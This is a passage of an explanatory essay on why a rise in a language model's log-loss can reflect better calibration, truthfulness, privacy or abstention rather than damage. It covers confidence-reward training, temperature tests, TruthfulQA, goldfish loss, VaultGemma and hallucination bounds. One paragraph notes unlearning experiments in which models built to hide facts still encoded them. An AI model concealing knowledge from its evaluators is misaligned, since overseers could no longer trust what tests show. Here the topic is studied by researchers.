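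This repair depends heavily on the training questions. When Jin and colleagues applied it using general instructions instead of exam questions, ECE on the exams was at least 0.17 in all four models, and in Vicuna-7B it rose from 0.058 to 0.175. Their own method trains a model to answer well while adjusting how strongly it favours each token, to keep its predictions on held-out questions less concentrated. It lowered Llama's ECE from 0.178 to 0.105 but reduced its accuracy by 2.4 points. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, and its accuracy fell by 8.2 points.

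Both studies evaluated the repairs by ECE and accuracy, not log-loss. Further training on exam questions could easily raise log-loss on web pages while improving calibration on exams.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reasoning models have a similar problem, because developers usually reward them only for correct final answers. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, even though it still got most of them wrong.

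Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write a confidence $q$ after each answer and changed the reward to

$$R = a-(q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, another measure of probability forecasts. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q=p$, and the expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

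Log-loss would not work in place of the Brier score. The expected reward would be $p$ minus the entropy of $p$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65, so in that range a model could do better by giving a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, for a reward of exactly 0. Damani and colleagues show that the Brier score avoids this problem because, unlike log-loss, it is bounded.

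They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier score also splits into calibration and refinement. Under the correctness reward, the model was almost 100% confident in every answer. If it had stated its accuracy, 63%, every time, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score $0.63\times0.37$, or 0.23. So about 0.14 of the 0.16 improvement came from removing overconfidence, and only about 0.02 from telling right answers from wrong ones.

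Damani and colleagues didn't report log-loss, but we can estimate it for the stated confidences. If the stated confidence is 99% for every answer and 63% of the answers are correct, the loss is 1.71 nats per answer. If the stated confidence is instead 63% for every answer, the loss is 0.66 nats.

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together causes a conflict when a model is overconfident, because an update that makes correct answers more likely also tends to raise confidence. Their method, DCPO, applies the accuracy reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. They compared it with Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, on five sets of mathematics problems:

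| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR cost either 3.9 points of accuracy or 0.9, depending on which of the correctness-only results one takes as the baseline.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) objects that Ma and colleagues' calibration reward is not a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the stated probability is the true one. Their reward penalises the absolute difference between confidence and a measure of accuracy. If the measure is whether one answer was right, and answers are right 70% of the time, the best confidence to state is 100%. Ma and colleagues partly avoid this by mixing in the share of correct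 answers among several attempts at the same problem. However, the version that used only single answers still had an ECE of 0.138, so the flaw did little harm in their experiments.

In these methods, the model writes its confidence as a number. Training the model to write better-calibrated numbers need not change the probabilities it gives to tokens on a web page, so better calibration of this kind doesn't imply a lower log-loss on web text.

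### A temperature test for a rise in log-loss

Temperature scaling can also help explain a rise in log-loss after a safety intervention. A researcher fits one temperature to the original model and another to the changed model on the same sample of held-out text, then measures all the losses on a second sample of the same kind. Let $L_0$ and $L_1$ be the losses before and after the intervention, and let $L_0^*$ and $L_1^*$ be the same losses at the fitted temperatures. Then

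$$L_1-L_0=\underbrace{\bigl[(L_1-L_1^*)-(L_0-L_0^*)\bigr]}_{\text{misplaced confidence}}+\underbrace{\bigl[L_1^*-L_0^*\bigr]}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The original model needs fitting too, because some of the miscalibration may predate the intervention. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses a similar check on the confidence implied by a model's raw scores. It fits a temperature on 500 held-out examples to distinguish models that are only overconfident from those with deeper miscalibration.

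Suppose a model correctly assigns a probability of 0.9 to half of the events and 0.5 to the rest. An intervention then leaves it unable to tell the halves apart, so it assigns 0.9 to every event. Its loss rises from 0.509 to 0.765 nats. A temperature of about 2.6 turns every 0.9 into 0.7 and lowers the loss to 0.611. Misplaced confidence therefore accounts for 0.154 of the rise, and the remaining 0.102 comes from the lost information.

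The test can also help with Intervention B, which raised the running example's loss by 0.03 on every kind of text and could have been either slight damage or a change of temperature. These invented results show how the possibilities would differ:

| Model | Log-loss | Fitted temperature | Log-loss at that temperature | Part of the rise that vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before B | 2.000 | 1.00 | 2.000 | |
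| After B, if it only sharpened the probabilities | 2.030 | 1.17 | 2.000 | All |
| After B, if it did both | 2.030 | 1.10 | 2.020 | One third |
| After B, if it only damaged prediction | 2.030 | 1.00 | 2.030 | None |

The rise in log-loss that remains after rescaling with a single temperature needs another explanation, which could be lost capability, a changed objective or an unfamiliar format. This remainder tends to overstate how much information the model has lost, because a single temperature corrects only one kind of miscalibration. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling removes all the calibration error in an idealised case with two balanced classes and normally distributed scores, but real text is more complicated.

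A temperature can't change the order of the options. As *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out, it can't move probability to outputs that a model ranks low. In the earlier refusal example, 98% of natural replies comply, and training cuts the model's probability of complying to 2%. Its loss on that choice rises from 0.10 to 3.83 nats. A temperature can at best flatten the two options to even odds, which lowers the loss to 0.69 nats. The test therefore leaves a remainder of about 0.6 nats above the original loss, even though swapping the two probabilities would restore that loss exactly.

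Fitting a temperature can't distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. In the unlearning experiments of *Compared to What?*, models built to hide facts had a loss of about 70 nats on the hidden answers. A high enough temperature spreads probability almost evenly over the 150,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about 11.9 nats. A temperature fitted to those answers would therefore remove at least 58 nats. The remaining loss could be close to the 11 nats of a model that never learned the facts, even though the hiding model's lower layers still encoded them.

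A very high fitted temperature is itself a warning sign. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted a temperature of about 47.9 to a model's stated confidence on medical questions, which compressed confidences of 0.5 to 1.0 into a range of 0.50 to 0.62. The rescaled confidences were better calibrated but no more useful for deciding which answers to trust.

If an intervention makes a model overconfident on code and underconfident on prose, the two errors can cancel, so the best single temperature may be 1 and rescaling would remove none of the rise in log-loss. Fitting a separate temperature for each kind of text would reveal both errors. Either method requires the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, which companies rarely provide for their closed models.

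Finally, the test measures confidence against whatever text the researcher chose. If that text is often wrong, the fitted temperature will make a model with better judgement look overconfident.

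## When the worse predictor is the better model

A model can reach the lowest possible log-loss only by matching its training text, mistakes included. That text contains repeated myths, passages copied from site to site, and facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the corpus. A model that handles such text as its users would want will often predict it worse. This is the strongest case for reading a rise in log-loss as an improvement, though good behaviour usually requires only a small rise.

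### Errors that people write

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer that is likely in a model's training text an "imitative falsehood". A wrong answer to a multiplication problem instead means that the model hasn't learned the text well enough. Better training on the same text should make multiplication errors rarer and imitative falsehoods more common.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. When they asked GPT-3 whether coughing can stop a heart attack, it answered that coughing can help. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said only that you smash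 a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

The researchers had tested many of the questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it reliably got right, so the results could have reflected some quirk of the wording. Two checks make that unlikely. Larger models did better when the researchers changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger GPT-Neo/J models were also less truthful, although the researchers had not used those models to select the questions.

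Several models released soon after these results scored higher, though the best was still far below the human score. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classed the pattern as "unwanted imitation". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But in pretraining, a base model still gets a lower loss by predicting myths where people write them.

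Imagine a physician who always answers correctly, and suppose that someone scores her by how well her answers predict the replies on an average web forum. She gives every wrong reply a probability of zero, so her log-loss becomes infinite at the first wrong reply. Even if she allows a 1% chance of the myth, she does badly on a question where 70% of the forum's replies repeat it:

| Answerer | Probability given to the truth | Log-loss on forum replies | Correct answers to patients |
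|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the forum | 0.30 | 0.61 | 30% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Believes the myth | 0.01 | 1.39 | 1% |
| Physician | 0.99 | 3.23 | 99% |

The physician has the highest loss and is the only one a patient should consult. But the person who believes the myth also has a higher loss than the one who matches the forum, so you can't tell from a high loss that advice is good.

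The physician's excess is 2.62 nats per reply, or 0.013 nats per token if replies are 200 tokens long. If such replies make up one in 1,000 tokens of a corpus, her accuracy would raise the running example's loss from 2.00 to about 2.00001. A developer therefore can't attribute a rise of 0.03 to correcting myths alone. A real physician would also word her replies differently from forum users, and the different wording could add far more to the loss than her medical knowledge does.

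### Passages that a model can recite

When a passage appears in many places on the web, the best predictor is nearly certain of each next word, and a model that is nearly certain of each next word can recite the passage. This creates copyright and privacy risks. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, propose a change to the training loss that prevents most recitation. Their "goldfish loss" leaves out a fixed selection of tokens:

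$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t} G_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here $G_t$ is 0 for tokens left out of the loss and 1 for the rest, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens included. The model still receives every token as input, as with the loss masking used to keep medical knowledge out of a model, but this method chooses which tokens to leave out regardless of subject. The usual setting leaves out about one in four.

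The same tokens have to be left out each time a passage appears, or the model would eventually train on every token in it. Hans and colleagues therefore compute a number from the 13 preceding tokens and leave out the next token if that number falls below a threshold. This omits the same words from copies of an article on different sites, even if their headers and advertisements differ.

Recitation stops because small uncertainties multiply. Suppose a model has memorised a passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.999. It will reproduce 256 tokens without error 77% of the time. If training leaves out every third token, and the model can guess those tokens with a probability of 0.95, it will do so only 1% of the time. The average log-loss on the passage rises only from 0.001 to 0.018 nats per token. A developer can therefore prevent nearly all long recitation while raising the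 loss on the passage very little.

Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles to provoke memorisation. The model could recite 84 of the articles after ordinary training and none after training with the goldfish loss. They also trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times. The goldfish models reproduced these passages about as poorly as a model that had never seen them, and their benchmark scores showed no systematic change.

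The method raised the loss on ordinary web text when both models were trained on the same amount of text, because the goldfish model learned from fewer of the tokens. The difference disappeared when both learned from 20 billion tokens, which required processing 26.7 billion for the goldfish model. So most of the rise came from less training, which a developer can make up for with more data and compute.

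Later studies found similar results in larger models. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model saw some passages 128 times, and its continuations of most of them scored above 0.95 on an overlap scale where 1 is a perfect copy. Goldfish models stayed below 0.4 and did as well or better on benchmarks, although that study left only 2% of tokens out of the loss. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used the goldfish loss to further train models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and exact recitation fell to about the level for unseen text. It rose slightly in the largest model, probably because that model had already memorised the omitted tokens in pretraining.

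The goldfish loss comes with no guarantee, and an attacker who already has a document can often still tell whether a model trained on it. With one test, Hans and colleagues identified more than 60% of the training documents while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others.

### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy does give a guarantee. It requires that adding or removing one training example should barely change the outcome of training. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

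$$\Pr[\text{training on } D \text{ gives a model in } S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{training on } D' \text{ gives a model in } S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. To provide this privacy, the training program limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the model.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start of pretraining. The privacy guarantee applied to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Because $\varepsilon$ was at most 2, including one sequence in the training data could make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a negligible $\delta$. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether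 it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even counting near matches, whereas every non-private Gemma model had reproduced some training text.

Privacy came at a considerable cost in capability:

| Model | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (private) | 39.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B (not private) | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 47.9% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. They don't report the log-loss of a matching non-private model, but the scores suggest it would be clearly lower than the private model's. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

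The guarantee covers single sequences, but the training mixture could include a document up to seven times. For seven copies of one sequence, the factor of 7.4 compounds to $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee is very weak. The goldfish loss has an advantage with repeated documents because it leaves out the same tokens from every copy.

The goldfish loss and differential privacy both make a model worse at predicting text and less likely to recite its training data. The goldfish loss removes little besides recitation, while differential privacy also removes much of what users want the model to know. Whether VaultGemma is the better model depends on how much its owner values a formal privacy guarantee.

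### Facts that appear only once

A good predictor would make some false statements even if its training data contained no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern in the training data could reveal, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday and where. A good predictor assigns probability to new sentences of this kind but has no way to distinguish the true ones, so when it writes one, the lunch is almost certainly made up.

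Let $m$ be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, $n$. Let $c$ be the model's miscalibration, $F$ the number of true facts and $H$ the number of plausible falsehoods. In the simplest version of the theorem, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{rate of false statements} \ge m - c - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

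An example with ten sentences about lunches shows why facts that appear once matter. Four sentences report Ana's lunch, four report Ben's, one reports Cara's and one reports Dev's. Two of the ten report a fact that appears only once, so $m$ is 0.2. This is also an estimate, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, of the chance that the next sentence from the same source will report a lunch not yet in the sample.

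Ten sentences are too few for a reliable estimate, so suppose there are a million and $m$ is still 0.2. A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its probability to lunches it has never read about. If there are a million plausible but made-up lunches for every real one, nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. The theorem's lower bound on the rate of false statements is $0.2 - 0 - 0.0003 - 0.007$, or about 19%.

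The proof assumes an idealised world in which each training document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the documents are independent samples from one unchanging source. Falsehoods must greatly outnumber truths, and after training, every unseen claim must be equally likely to be true. Calibration here applies to whole claims instead of tokens. Claims that the model makes with a given probability must appear in natural text with that same probability, on average.

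These assumptions limit what the theorem explains. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to the lunches of someone who eats the same thing every day. It also doesn't explain invented book titles, because most real titles appear many times in a large corpus. Kalai and Vempala suggest that those inventions have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. They also relax some of the assumptions, but *Innovation* (2026) notes that one of the resulting bounds is uninformative if the corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen claims.

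A model that invents less than this has a higher log-loss. Suppose the lunch model's probability of stating an unseen claim falls from 20% to 2%. Its loss rises by $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, on the 20% of new sentences that report an unseen lunch, and falls by 0.20 nats on the rest. The average rise is 0.30 nats per sentence. A model that never stated an unseen claim would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to sentences that do occur.

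### Miscalibration that helps and miscalibration that harms

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether deliberate miscalibration reduces false statements. They fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In one experiment, they trained T5-Small on data in which about 28% of the facts appeared only once, and they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. The model's miscalibration and its KL divergence from the training data both rose, while its rate of false statements fell by about 40%.

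This comes close to directly demonstrating that a worse predictor can be more truthful. However, the model's error rate on direct questions levelled off after the change, whereas it kept falling without the repeats. The method was also less effective in GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chat models. It reduced GPT-2's false statements by only 8 to 10%, and only when the repeats came at the start of training. Repeats at the end made false statements more common.

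Other kinds of miscalibration do harm. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one of Miao and Kearns's experiments in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, using a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. Repeating some facts modestly reduced false statements. Adding the kind of random noise used for privacy increased them, because it moved probability to word combinations that never appeared in the data.

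VaultGemma had the same problem. Ramesh and colleagues asked models to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and used a program to check each claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2, which predates the articles. VaultGemma therefore invents more than the other Gemma models, although it recites less.

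Lower log-loss didn't reliably mean fewer falsehoods either. Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy. The private version often had lower perplexity on the science articles, but the science articles it wrote were less accurate.

### Saying "I don't know"

A model can also avoid inventing facts by admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the theorem to models that answer questions and can abstain. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But they argue that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent anything, though it would predict text very poorly.

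Kalai and colleagues show that training for low log-loss pushes a model towards calibration. If the model gives too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling that probability down lowers the loss, and training tends to make this correction. They conclude that a model that makes no errors must be miscalibrated, so it can't be at the minimum of log-loss.

Abstaining, like refusing, raises log-loss because people seldom do it in writing. If people admit ignorance in 1% of their replies to some kind of question, training a model to go from that rate to 90% raises its loss by about 2.2 nats per reply. For questions the model can't answer, most users would prefer the version that abstains more, even though its loss is higher.

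Post-training could teach this behaviour, but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that abstains gets nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated target $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence $p$ then expects to score

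$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a blind guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average.

### Knowledge and conduct

A good predictor may encode the truth and still predict a falsehood because the context makes the falsehood more likely to come next. On this view, low log-loss does not indicate that a model lacks the correct information, and training it to be truthful improves its behavior without adding new information.

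Predicting myths well can require knowledge of who believes them. Suppose that half of the replies in a corpus come from a forum where 70% repeat a myth, and half from medical journals where 2% do. A model that distinguishes the two sources can have an average loss of 0.35 nats per reply, while a model that doesn't can do no better than 0.65. The better predictor outputs the myth on the forum and the truth in the journals, and it has learned more than a model that outputs either one everywhere. The physician might also predict the forum very well if asked. Her loss was high because her answers to patients were treated as predictions.

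The experiments with GPT-3 support this view. Lin and colleagues found that changing the prompt significantly changed how truthful the same model was, although its parameters, and so its knowledge, stayed the same. Kalai and Vempala point to research in which models could often detect when they had made something up. They expect that even a superintelligent model would invent facts if its only goal were accurate prediction.

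People who use a model rely on its answers. Someone who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack is in danger if the model answers yes, regardless of what it would have written in a medical journal. Lin and colleagues adopted this standard when they defined an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Even with the best prompt, 42% of GPT-3's answers were false, so good prompting wasn't enough to bring out whatever GPT-3 had learned.

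The reply is convincing for a developer deciding whether to release a chatbot, because the model's conduct affects users. The objection matters more to a regulator who wants to know what a model could do if someone misused it, because a model trained to be truthful keeps its dangerous knowledge. The objection is weaker for the other faults. A goldfish model never trained on the missing tokens, so it can't be suppressing them, and no model has the details of a lunch that was never described to it.

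### Choosing the standard first

Judging a model by its conduct still leaves open which conduct counts. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, a model that answers "No comment" to everything is perfectly truthful, so they also measured how informative the answers were. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule combines the two, but the result depends on the penalty. Here are four invented models that answer the same 100 questions:

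| Model | Log-loss | True | False | Abstains | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −500 |
| Trained to abstain when unsure | 2.03 | 68 | 7 | 25 | 68 | 61 | −65 |
| Trained to abstain always | 2.03 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged by random noise | 2.03 | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62 | 24 | −660 |

The original model scores highest when wrong answers carry no penalty. With a penalty of 1, the model that abstains when unsure scores highest. With a penalty of 19, which corresponds to a confidence target of 95%, the model that never answers scores highest. The three altered models have the same log-loss, although one is useful, one is useless and one is damaged.

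A developer therefore has to set the standard before the intervention, as with the test mixture for a reweighted model. The standard should specify the questions, the penalty for a false answer, how much recitation to allow and the largest acceptable fall in other abilities. The penalty might be high for a medical assistant and low for a brainstorming tool. If the altered model then meets the standard and the original doesn't, the developer can fairly call it better for that use. A rise in log-loss alone can't show this, because a damaged model can have the same rise.
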